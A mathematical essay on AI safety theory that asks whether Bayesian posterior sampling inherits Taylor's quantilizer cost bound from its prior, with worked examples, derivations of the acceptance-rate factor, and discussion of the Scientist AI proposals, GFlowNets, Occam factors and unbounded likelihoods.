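# Posterior Sampling as Quantilization with the Prior as the Trusted Base Distribution

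## Posterior sampling, quantilizers and the question that joins them

Posterior sampling picks an explanation of some data at random, with higher probability for explanations that were plausible beforehand and fit the data well. A quantilizer is a decision rule from AI safety research that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution over options. Its average harm is at most a fixed multiple of that distribution's average harm. Does posterior sampling have a similar guarantee if the starting probabilities of the explanations serve as the trusted distribution?

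People often defend sampling as gentler than always taking the top-scoring option. That may well be right, but it doesn't specify how much gentler sampling is. The quantilizer is useful here because its gentleness can be expressed as a number, which raises the question of whether the same is true of a posterior.

### Bayes' rule on a small case

An electric heater in a greenhouse has shut off at three in the morning two nights in a row. Suppose the owner considers only three hypotheses: a loose plug, a thermostat that fails in the cold, and a forgotten timer. The prior $\pi(h)$ is the probability she gives to hypothesis $h$ before taking the data into account. She knows heaters, and gives 90% to the plug, 9% to the thermostat and 1% to the timer.

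The likelihood $L(h)$ is the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives to the observed data $D$, which here means two failures at the same hour. A loose plug could fail at any time, so call its likelihood 0.06. A thermostat that dislikes the cold would tend to fail in the coldest part of the night (0.40), and a timer would produce exactly this pattern (1). Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{\pi(h)\,L(h)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,L(h').$$

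The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of $h$ given the data. $Z$ is the evidence, the prior-weighted average of the likelihood. Dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. Here $Z = 0.054 + 0.036 + 0.010 = 0.100$.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose plug | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
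| Cold thermostat | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 0.36 | 4 |
| Forgotten timer | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 10 |

The last column is the density ratio, which is an item's probability under the selection rule divided by its probability under the starting distribution. For a posterior, this ratio is always $L(h)/Z$.

The owner could use the table to pick the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which is always the timer, or the one with the highest posterior, which is always the plug. In posterior sampling, she instead draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities of 54%, 36% and 10%, and acts as if it were true. She could also answer a question such as "will it fail tonight?" without choosing a hypothesis, by averaging the three hypotheses' predictions with the posterior as weights. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. When there are too many hypotheses to list, they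 commonly estimate it by averaging the predictions of several posterior draws.

Each hypothesis $h$ also has a cost $c(h)$, a non-negative measure of the harm that follows if someone draws $h$ and uses it. Suppose an owner who believes in the timer opens a live junction box to look for it, at a cost of 100, and the other two beliefs are harmless. The average cost is then 1 for a draw from the prior, 10 for a draw from the posterior, and 100 for following the likelihood alone.

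Taking the hypothesis with the highest posterior does no harm in this case, but only because the harm happens to lie with other hypotheses. A rule that always returns the same hypothesis raises that hypothesis's probability from $\pi(h)$ to 1, so its density ratio is $1/\pi(h)$. For the loose plug, this ratio is only 1.1. In a space of billions of detailed theories, the top-ranked one may have had a prior of $10^{-12}$, which would make the ratio a trillion.

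### Why the top of the ranking is a bad place to look

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. Several mechanisms go by that name, and the one that matters here requires only selection, without any cheating or feedback.

An option's score is $S = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is the error in the score. Picking the option with the highest $S$ favors both high $V$ and high $E$, because the score doesn't distinguish between them. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, then on average half of any score is error. With unit variances, the best-scoring of a thousand options has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3. With a million options, these rise to roughly 6.9 and 3.4. Searching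 more options therefore raises the winner's expected true value, but it also raises the expected error in its score.

Suppose instead that one option in the million has a freak error of +50 and is actually a disaster. A maximizer will certainly choose it, but someone who picks at random from the top 1%, which is ten thousand options, has a one in ten thousand chance of choosing it.

It is not obvious whether a posterior sampler fares more like the maximizer or the random picker. It draws hypotheses in proportion to prior times likelihood, so a hypothesis with a tiny prior can still have nearly all the posterior probability if its likelihood is vastly higher than that of every other hypothesis. Knowing that the sampler chooses randomly is therefore little help in predicting which of the two it will resemble.

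### Where the question arises

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base a safety proposal on the Bayesian posterior. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, explains observations and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. A world model generates explanatory theories, with the posterior over theories as its target, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories' predictions. The prior favours shorter theories, falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If each bit halves the probability, a theory twenty bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. They leave open which language to use when counting the bits.

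Bengio and colleagues' safety argument is largely an argument against committing to one theory. Ordinary training objectives give equal scores to two explanations that fit the data equally well, so a learner loses nothing by putting all its belief in one of them. If an action is harmful only under the other explanation, the learner will not warn of the harm, whereas a posterior keeps both explanations. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the difference between maximizing a reward, which can settle on any one high-reward policy, and matching it, which looks for all of them. They also warn of "false treasures", where an overconfident model of the world predicts a high return that does not exist in reality. An optimizer will seek these out, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. The argument gives a good reason to prefer the posterior to a single best fit, but it does not establish how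 much more harmful a draw from the posterior could be than a draw from the prior.

LawZero, the organization where Bengio and others are developing the design, has since described it in more detail. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a generator that proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator that assigns them probabilities. The estimator has to approve what the generator produces, so the generator need not be reliable. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and has no incentive to run an experiment that would decide between them. LawZero's plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, treats the hypotheses as latent variables, meaning claims that nobody directly observes to be true or false, so the system has to weigh them against the evidence.

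*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal treatment. Training pushes a network, the Predictor, towards the posterior $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ a fixed dataset. A second component, the Explainer, proposes small sets of latent statements that might bear on a query. The Predictor supplies the probabilities of those statements, and the system can average its answer over several such sets. Sampled hypotheses therefore affect the system's answers, so it matters how often a harmful one is sampled.

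Bengio and colleagues come close to quantilizer reasoning at two points in that paper. In a remark on the prior, they posit that under a broad prior over causal models, the mechanisms that could support a difficult, harmful course of events should take up only a small part of the space, because most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure this requires. Quantilization needs this kind of claim about its base distribution. They offer the claim as an intuition to motivate later assumptions and do not prove it.

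Their main safety theorem also has a familiar shape:

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

When randomly initialized Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. Like a quantilizer's guarantee, this multiplies a base fraction by a factor, but the base here is the distribution of networks at initialization, not the prior over hypotheses. The theorem also assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, and the paper acknowledges that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which properties of a prior carry over to its posterior.

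The other component is a sampler. Exact posteriors over theories can't be computed because $Z$ is a sum over too many theories, and the Scientist AI papers suggest GFlowNets as one way around this. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, by Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), introduced GFlowNets for designing molecules (the first author is Emmanuel Bengio; Yoshua Bengio is a co-author). Molecule design involves a kind of Goodhart problem. A chemist can easily score candidate molecules with a computed proxy, but only a laboratory assay reveals whether they work, so the success of a batch clustered around the top-scoring molecule depends on the proxy being right about that molecule. Bengio, Jain and colleagues wanted a generator that produces each object $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $R(x)$ is a positive reward and $Z$ is the sum of all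 rewards.

A GFlowNet builds an object one step at a time and assigns a flow to each step, as if water ran from the empty starting point through partial objects to finished ones. The flow into each partial object must equal the flow out of it, and the flow that leaves at a finished object must equal that object's reward. If these conditions hold, the total flow at the start is $Z$, and a sampler that chooses each step in proportion to its flow ends at $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. The proof also covers objects that can be reached by many routes.

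If $R(h) = \pi(h)L(h)$, this is a posterior sampler and $Z$ is the evidence. In the heater example, the first step chooses between "something is broken" (flow 0.090) and "somebody set it that way" (flow 0.010), and the next step splits the broken branch into plug (0.054) and thermostat (0.036). The sampler reaches the plug with probability $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, which is its posterior probability. In practice a neural network estimates the flows, and the result is exact only if training reaches a global minimum of the loss. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had so far tried these methods only on domain-specific theories with fairly short descriptions.

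### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. She was concerned about a powerful system maximizing a utility function that leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI's 2015 announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a stock-trading system that makes money with no regard for whether it crashes the market.

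The rule needs a base distribution $\gamma$ over options, a score $s(x)$ for each option and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. Rank the options by score and go down the list until the options passed have a total probability of $q$ under $\gamma$. Then draw from that top portion, in proportion to $\gamma$. The only fuss is at the edge, where an option, or a group of options with tied scores, may straddle the line. Let $t$ be the score at which the running total reaches $q$, and write $\gamma(s>t)$ for the base probability of all options that score above $t$. The $q$-quantilizer is then

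$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} \gamma(x)/q & \text{if } s(x) > t,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma(x)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q-\gamma(s>t)}{\gamma(s=t)} & \text{if } s(x) = t,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } s(x) < t. \end{cases}$$

In the heater example, the quantilizer uses the prior as its base, the likelihood as its score and $q = 0.05$. The timer scores highest and gets probability $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. The thermostat straddles the cutoff and gets the remaining 0.8, which leaves nothing for the plug.

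At $q = 1$ the rule returns the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer over everything to which the base assigns positive probability. If $q$ isn't tiny, one can implement the rule crudely by drawing a large batch from $\gamma$, keeping the best-scoring fraction $q$, and picking one of those at random.

MIRI suggests using the actions a human might take as the base, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The result would be a compromise between a person and a maximizer, because selecting by score makes useful actions more likely while the base keeps bizarre ones unlikely.

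### The cost constraint

The safety property is a statement about costs that nobody has to know. Say that a rule $P$ satisfies Taylor's cost constraint at level $q$ if, for every non-negative cost function $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. If $c$ is 1 for catastrophic options and 0 for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe, so a catastrophe with a one in a million chance under the base has at most a one in ten thousand chance under a 0.01-quantilizer. The freak option among the million was an example that met this bound exactly.

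"For every cost function" sounds like a lot to check. In fact the constraint is equivalent to a cap on the density ratio, item by item:

$$P(x) \le \frac{\gamma(x)}{q} \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The constraint follows from the cap. Multiplying both sides of the cap by $c(x)$ preserves the inequality because $c(x)$ is not negative, and summing over all $x$ then gives $\mathbb{E}_P[c] \le \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]/q$.

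For the other direction, suppose that the cap fails at some item $x^*$, so that $P(x^*) > \gamma(x^*)/q$. Choose the cost function that is 1 at $x^*$ and 0 everywhere else. Its expected cost is $P(x^*)$ under the rule and $\gamma(x^*)$ under the base, so the rule's cost is more than $1/q$ times the base's, and the constraint fails for this $c$. A rule that meets the constraint for all costs therefore cannot break the cap anywhere. In particular, it can never choose something to which the base gives zero probability. $\square$

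The quantilizer respects the cap by construction, since the fraction in the middle line of its definition never exceeds one. The proof isn't specific to quantilizers, though. Any rule that turns one distribution into another satisfies the constraint with a factor equal to its largest density ratio, if that ratio is finite. This is the smallest factor that works. What a posterior inherits from its prior therefore depends on how large $L(h)/Z$ can get. The maximum is 10 in the heater example. In general, it is one over the acceptance rate, where the acceptance rate is the evidence divided by the largest likelihood.

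The theorem requires costs to be non-negative, and this condition matters. Suppose half the actions in the base distribution do 100 units of harm and the other half do 100 units of good, so the average net cost is zero. If a faulty score ranks the harmful half on top, a 0.5-quantilizer has an average net cost of 100, which is not a multiple of zero. The theorem still holds for the harm alone, which averages 50 under the base and 100, or twice as much, under the quantilizer. But that is no reassurance here, because the quantilizer has kept the harmful actions and discarded the good ones that offset them. MIRI lists this as a known weakness, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also behave poorly in repeated games.

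### The best rule under the cap

Many rules satisfy the cap, including the useless rule of drawing from the base and ignoring the score. The reason to prefer the quantilizer is that it gets the highest expected score the cap allows.

The cap limits the probability of each option $x$ to $\gamma(x)/q$. If a rule gives a high-scoring option less than its cap while a lower-scoring option has some probability, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher raises the expected score without breaking any cap, so that rule was not the best. The best rule therefore gives options their full cap, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total probability reaches one. A set of options with base probability $\gamma(A)$ can receive at most $\gamma(A)/q$, which equals one when $\gamma(A) = q$. The best rule is therefore the quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion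 to $\gamma$. The only free choice is how to divide probability among options tied at the cutoff.

A designer who cares about expected score, and whose only protection against unknown costs is the cap, therefore has no reason to use anything other than a quantilizer. This is a fairly demanding standard for any other rule to meet, including posterior sampling.

### A factor needs something to multiply

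The constraint is relative to the base distribution $\gamma$. With $q = 0.01$, the factor is 100 whether the base is a careful human professional or random motor commands. If the base has a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the guarantee is a chance of at most one in ten thousand, which might be tolerable for a single decision. If the base has a one in twenty chance, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. In general, the bound on a bad event is uninformative once the event's base probability reaches $q$, because the entire top fraction may then consist of that event.

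The base's probability of disaster must therefore shrink in proportion to $q$. Someone who wants $q = 1/1000$ and at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster needs a base in which the chance is one in a billion, and needs some reason to believe that figure. For human actions there is at least some evidence, because people have done most ordinary things many times and others have recorded the accidents, but even then a rate of one in a billion would be hard to establish.

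When the options are hypotheses and the base is a prior, the factor multiplies $\sum_h \pi(h)\,c(h)$, the average harm from picking a hypothesis from the prior before seeing any data and then using it. Few people consider this sum when choosing a prior. They want the prior to predict well or be simple, and such a prior may not be safe. In the greenhouse example, the sum was 1, from a single hypothesis with a prior of 1% and a cost of 100. If the owner had started with a prior of 20% on the timer, the same two nights would have given a factor of about 3.5 instead of 10, but an expected cost of about 70.

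## The cost bound that every posterior satisfies, and how large its factor gets

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by $L(h)/Z$. Write $L_{\max}$ for the largest likelihood among hypotheses with positive prior probability, and suppose for now that it is finite. No hypothesis can then gain more than a factor of $L_{\max}/Z$, so for every non-negative cost function

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \;=\; \sum_h \pi(h)\,\frac{L(h)}{Z}\,c(h) \;\le\; \frac{L_{\max}}{Z}\sum_h \pi(h)\,c(h) \;=\; \frac{1}{q^*}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c], \qquad q^* = \frac{Z}{L_{\max}}.$$

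This is Taylor's cost constraint with the acceptance rate $q^*$ in place of $q$. For the greenhouse heater, $q^*$ is 0.1, which gives the factor of 10 found earlier.

Posterior sampling inherits a quantilizer-style bound from its prior. The proof is only three lines of algebra, which is a reason to doubt how much it establishes. It doesn't use the fact that $L(h)$ is the probability of some data, so the owner could fill the likelihood column with random numbers between 0 and 1, multiply by the prior, normalise, and get a distribution that also satisfies the bound. The bound holds for any bounded, non-negative score whose average under the prior is positive, whereas guarantees that the posterior is accurate need a correct model.

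People also use the same algebra with scores that are not likelihoods. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) uses a fine-tuned language model's distribution over responses as the base and scores each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is a learned reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. The acceptance rate is the average of $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$ under the base distribution. If the rewards span a range of at most $5\beta$, the factor is at most $e^5$, or about 148, regardless of how good the reward model is.

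### Where the acceptance rate gets its name

Rejection sampling is the simplest exact way to draw from a posterior. Each attempt draws a hypothesis $h$ from the prior and keeps it with probability $L(h)/L_{\max}$, and attempts repeat until one is kept. A single attempt draws and keeps $h$ with probability $\pi(h)L(h)/L_{\max}$. Summing over all hypotheses gives $Z/L_{\max}$, which is $q^*$, and dividing by that sum gives the posterior, $\pi(h)L(h)/Z$.

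If the greenhouse owner makes 1,000 draws from her prior, about 900 are loose plugs, and she keeps 54 of them. About 90 are thermostats, and she keeps 36. The other ten are timers, and she keeps them all. The timers' share rises from 10 in 1,000 to 10 in 100 only because she discarded other draws.

This picture gives another proof of the bound. On average it takes $1/q^*$ prior draws to get one that survives. The expected total cost of all the draws, including the discarded ones, is the average number of draws times the average cost of each, or $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]/q^*$. The owner incurs only the cost of the draw she keeps, so her expected cost can't be higher than that. The two are equal only if the discarded draws are all harmless, which happens when every harmful hypothesis fits as well as the best one does.

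*Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018) starts from the observation that when a sampler draws hypotheses from the prior, it accepts each with probability proportional to its likelihood, and that it can make this random choice without even calculating the likelihood. For discrete data, the sampler can generate a fake data set from each hypothesis and keep the hypothesis if the fake data match the real data. A hypothesis passes this test with probability $L(h)$, so the expected share of draws that pass is $Z$. A sampler that knows $L_{\max}$ can keep $1/L_{\max}$ times as many draws.

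A quantilizer that uses the likelihood as its score also filters draws from the prior, but with a hard cutoff instead of a coin flip. *Nested Sampling* (2026), a guide to a family of methods for computing the evidence, describes a step that draws from the prior and keeps every draw whose likelihood exceeds a threshold. The share it keeps is the prior probability that the likelihood exceeds the threshold, which is a quantilizer's $q$ (ties aside). Both $q$ and $q^*$ are therefore shares of prior draws that pass a filter.

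DiazDelaO, Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian updating and model class selection with Subset Simulation*, study the effect of getting $L_{\max}$ wrong. Their field is engineering, where the hypotheses might be stiffness values for a building and the data its recorded vibrations. If the assumed maximum is too high, the sampler wastes draws but still returns the right posterior. If it is too low, the sampler accepts every hypothesis whose likelihood is above it, and the result moves back towards the prior. They treat this as a bias to remove, which is right for inference. But the sampler also keeps more of its draws, which lowers the factor in the cost bound, since that factor is still one over the share kept.

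### When the cost actually rises

The bound is a worst case over all possible costs. The exact change in cost is also easy to write down. The expected cost under the posterior is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[cL]/Z$, and by the definition of covariance $\mathbb{E}_\pi[cL] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\,Z + \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(c, L)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(c, L)}{Z}.$$

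The covariance is taken under the prior. Conditioning on data raises the expected cost only if high-cost hypotheses tend to fit the data better than average, and lowers it if they tend to fit worse. In the greenhouse example, the expected cost under the prior is 1 and the covariance is $1 - 1 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. Dividing by $Z = 0.1$ gives an increase of 9, so the expected cost under the posterior is 10.

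This identity is a special case of the Price equation from biology, which splits the change in a population's average trait into the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and a term for changes in the traits themselves. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats Bayesian updating as an instance of the equation. The hypotheses are the population, cost is the trait, and $L(h)/Z$ is relative fitness. The cost of a hypothesis doesn't change when data arrive, so only the covariance remains. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) makes the same comparison in more detail, and describes updating as natural selection without variation. Updating adds no new hypotheses, so a posterior can only redistribute probability among those the prior already contained.

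If the cost is 1 on a set $B$ of harmful hypotheses and 0 elsewhere, the identity becomes

$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{\pi(B)} \;=\; \frac{\text{average likelihood within } B}{\text{average likelihood overall}},$$

with both averages weighted by the prior. The comparison is with the average hypothesis, and the average hypothesis may be terrible. If nearly everything in the prior gives the data a probability of $10^{-30}$, a harmful theory that gives them $10^{-25}$ explains very little and still becomes a hundred thousand times more probable.

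### A thousand hypotheses

Take 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior probability. One has a cost of 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so a draw from the prior has an expected cost of 1. Ten of the hypotheses have likelihood 0.5 and the other 990 have likelihood 0.001. Then

$$Z = \frac{10 \times 0.5 + 990 \times 0.001}{1000} = 0.00599, \qquad \frac{1}{q^*} = \frac{0.5}{0.00599} \approx 83.5.$$

If the harmful hypothesis is among the ten that fit well, its posterior probability is about 8.35% and the expected cost is 83.5, exactly the maximum the bound allows. If it is among the other 990, the expected cost is about 0.17, roughly a sixth of what it was under the prior. A maximizer would return one of the ten that fit well, at a cost of 1,000 if it picked the harmful one.

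Suppose that the harmful hypothesis is equally likely to be any of the thousand, regardless of fit. The expected cost is then $0.01 \times 83.5 + 0.99 \times 0.17$, which is 1 before rounding, the same as for the prior. The covariance between harm and fit is zero on average, so the factor of 83.5 isn't needed here. The bound includes it because harm and fit could go together.

### How the factor grows with data

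Data make some hypotheses fit much better than others, so one would expect the factor to grow as they accumulate. For a list of separate hypotheses, there is a ceiling. Let $\hat h$ be the best-fitting hypothesis. The evidence is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $\pi(\hat h)L_{\max}$. Therefore $Z \ge \pi(\hat h)L_{\max}$, and dividing by $L_{\max}$ gives

$$q^* \ge \pi(\hat h).$$

The factor never exceeds $1/\pi(\hat h)$, which is the factor for a rule that always returns the best-fitting hypothesis. If several hypotheses tie for best, the sum of their prior probabilities replaces $\pi(\hat h)$. In the example above, the ten best-fitting hypotheses have a combined prior of 0.01, so the factor can't exceed 100.

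In the heater example, the factor climbs towards this ceiling if the heater keeps failing at three in the morning. Suppose each further pair of nights multiplies the likelihoods by the same 0.06, 0.40 and 1. The factor is 10 after two nights, 36 after four, 63 after six and 92 after ten, and it approaches 100 because the timer's prior was 1%. By then the sampler draws the timer nearly every time, so its randomness no longer offers protection. The factor can also fall. If the heater next fails at noon, the timer is ruled out, and if the thermostat now fits best, the factor is at most $1/0.09$, or about 11.

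A ceiling of 100 is fine, but few interesting priors have one that low. Bengio and colleagues want a length-based prior for their Scientist AI. If each bit halves the probability under that prior and the best-fitting theory is 40 bits long, which is short for a theory, the ceiling is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

When a parameter can take any value in a range, the sums become integrals and no single value has positive prior probability, so this ceiling disappears. Take a coin whose chance of heads $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If $n$ tosses give exactly half heads, the likelihood peaks at $\theta = 1/2$ with the value $2^{-n}$, and the evidence is one over $(n+1)\binom{n}{n/2}$. The factor is therefore

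$$\frac{1}{q^*} = \frac{n+1}{2^n}\binom{n}{n/2} \approx 0.8\sqrt{n}.$$

That is about 8 after 100 tosses and 80 after 10,000. The factor depends on the outcomes as well as the number of tosses. If every toss comes up heads, it is $n+1$, or 101 after 100 tosses.

For several independent coins, each with its own uniform prior, the factors multiply. This is where the trouble starts.

| Coins | 100 tosses each | 10,000 tosses each | 1,000,000 tosses each |
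|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 2 | 65 | 6,400 | 640,000 |
| 10 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{29}$ |

For a small model of ten coins and only a hundred tosses of each, the factor is already a billion. If disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the prior, the bound guarantees nothing about its chance under the posterior.

The same growth occurs in any model whose posterior narrows to a bell-shaped peak. As DiazDelaO and colleagues observe, the region where the posterior is substantial generally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. With $d$ parameters, its volume shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, and since the posterior still has to pack a total probability of one into that volume, its height relative to the prior grows like $n^{d/2}$. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the peak by a Gaussian of the same curvature, supplies the constant:

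$$\frac{1}{q^*} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{d/2}\,\sqrt{\det J}}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\;\pi(\hat\theta)}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting parameter value, $\pi(\hat\theta)$ is the prior density there, and $\pi$ on its own is the constant 3.14.... $J$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, per observation. For the coin that lands heads in half of the observed flips, $d = 1$, $J = 4$ and the prior density is 1, which gives the $0.8\sqrt{n}$ found above.

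### The Occam factor

Statisticians have known this quantity for decades under another name. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, wanted a way to choose between models without always favouring the most flexible one. He approximated the evidence for a model as its best-fit likelihood multiplied by an Occam factor, a number below one that penalises the model for the freedom of its parameters. Rearranging, the Occam factor is $Z/L_{\max}$. It is the acceptance rate $q^*$, up to the approximation. (MacKay evaluates the fit at the peak of the posterior and not of the likelihood, but with a flat prior the two coincide.)

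For one parameter with a flat prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. MacKay suggests picturing a model as many interchangeable submodels, where the data rule out all but one. The Occam factor is then one over the number of submodels, so the cost factor $1/q^*$ equals that number. A model that needs fine tuning to fit the data has a small Occam factor, which gives it a heavy penalty in MacKay's comparison and a large cost factor.

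Hergt, Henrot-Versillé and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification*, use an exact version of the relation. For any parameter value $\theta$ at all,

$$\ln Z = \ln L(\theta) - \ln\frac{P(\theta \mid D)}{\pi(\theta)},$$

which is Bayes' rule with the terms moved around. They call the last term an Occam penalty. At the best fit, the penalty is $\ln(1/q^*)$ with no approximation. Their comparison of cosmological models also makes clear which parameters count. A parameter that the data don't constrain leaves both the evidence and the best fit unchanged, so it adds nothing to the penalty, and the $d$ in $n^{d/2}$ is the number of parameters that the data actually pin down.

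Hergt and colleagues use a prior that lets the Hubble parameter, which measures how fast the universe expands, lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 in its usual units. If the data narrowed it to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, that parameter would contribute a factor of $0.5/(0.005 \times 2.5)$, or about 40. Six such parameters, if they were uncorrelated, would give a factor of 40 to the sixth power, or about four billion. Correlations among them would make the peak narrower in some direction and the factor larger.

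Widening the prior increases the factor. Doubling the range of each of ten parameters, for example, multiplies it by 1,024. But if all the harmful hypotheses lie within the old range, the wider prior also divides their prior probability by 1,024, so the product of the two, which limits the actual cost, doesn't change. The limit increases only if the added range also contains harmful hypotheses.

### Can a better prior keep the factor small?

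A careful designer might hope to find a prior for which the factor stays modest whatever data turn up. For most models there isn't one. Multiplying the definition of $q^*$ through gives $Z(D)/q^*(D) = L_{\max}(D)$ for each possible data set $D$. Now add this up over all data sets that could have occurred:

$$\sum_D Z(D)\,\frac{1}{q^*(D)} \;=\; \sum_D L_{\max}(D).$$

The left-hand side is the average of the factor, weighted by the probability $Z(D)$ that the prior assigns to each data set. The right-hand side depends on the prior only through which hypotheses have positive weight. A different prior over the same hypotheses can therefore only move the large factors from some data sets to others. For the coin, the sum is about 13 at 100 tosses and 126 at 10,000, so every prior that covers the whole range from 0 to 1 has some data set for which the factor is at least that large. For a list of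 $K$ hypotheses, the sum is at most $K$.

The quantity $\ln(1/q^*)$ also appears in information theory, as the regret of a forecaster who predicts a sequence using the prior-weighted mixture of hypotheses. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) defines regret as the logarithm of the ratio between the sequence's likelihood under the best-fitting hypothesis and its probability under the mixture. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, which treats learning as data compression, says this regret grows as $(k/2)\log n$ in a regular model with $k$ parameters.

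Forecasters consider a regret of $(k/2)\log n$ very good, because the log-likelihood typically grows in proportion to $n$ and the regret per observation becomes negligible. But the cost factor is the exponential of the regret, so it grows like $n^{k/2}$. A mixture can therefore predict nearly as well as the best model chosen in hindsight, while a draw from its posterior has almost no guarantee against rare harms.

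### The peak and the typical draw

The posterior's peak determines the bound, but draws from a posterior with many parameters hardly ever land there. Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying dimensionality*, work this out for a Gaussian posterior with $d$ parameters and a uniform prior. The average log density ratio under the posterior is the KL divergence $\mathcal{D}$. The largest log ratio is $\mathcal{D} + d/2$, and most draws have a log ratio within about $\sqrt{d/2}$ of $\mathcal{D}$. Their example has $d = 16$, chosen to resemble the constraints from the Planck satellite's observations. The density ratio at the peak is then $e^8$, or about 3,000, times that of a draw with the average log ratio.

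So the bound is very pessimistic for many costs. A cost can grow by the full factor only if it is concentrated in a tiny neighbourhood of the best fit. Anyone who can rule that out can use a much smaller factor, but ruling it out requires knowing something about where the harm is. Taylor's constraint was attractive because it required no such knowledge.

The gap between the peak and the typical draw also makes $q^*$ hard to measure. Direct rejection sampling is impractical when the acceptance rate is one in a billion, and DiazDelaO and colleagues note that acceptance is often very low once there is a reasonable amount of data. They instead use Subset Simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. With perhaps a thousand samples per stage, and a tenth of them kept each time, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. DiazDelaO and colleagues can tell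 when the procedure has passed the unknown $L_{\max}$ because the running estimate of the evidence stops changing.

It would take less computation to estimate the evidence by some method and take $L_{\max}$ from the best of a batch of posterior draws. Handley and Lemos warn that the best point in such a batch will lie below the true maximum. In their 16-dimensional Gaussian case, the best of a thousand independent draws typically falls short by a factor of about six. Underestimating $L_{\max}$ makes the cost factor look smaller than it is.

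### When the likelihood has no maximum

Everything so far assumed a finite $L_{\max}$, but some ordinary models violate this. One example is a mixture of two bell curves with unknown means and standard deviations, fitted to a set of measurements. If one curve is centred on a single measurement and its standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, its height at that measurement is $0.4/\sigma$, which grows without limit. The other curve keeps the densities of the remaining measurements positive, so the likelihood of the whole data set goes to infinity.

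*A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces this observation back to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956. These degenerate solutions also cause trouble in practice, because once the standard fitting algorithm comes close to one, it moves towards it and diverges extremely fast. The problem persists in higher dimensions. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* gives an example with ten components in two dimensions, where maximum likelihood tends towards needle-sharp curves, and shows that the likelihood can be unbounded even when the component means are fixed.

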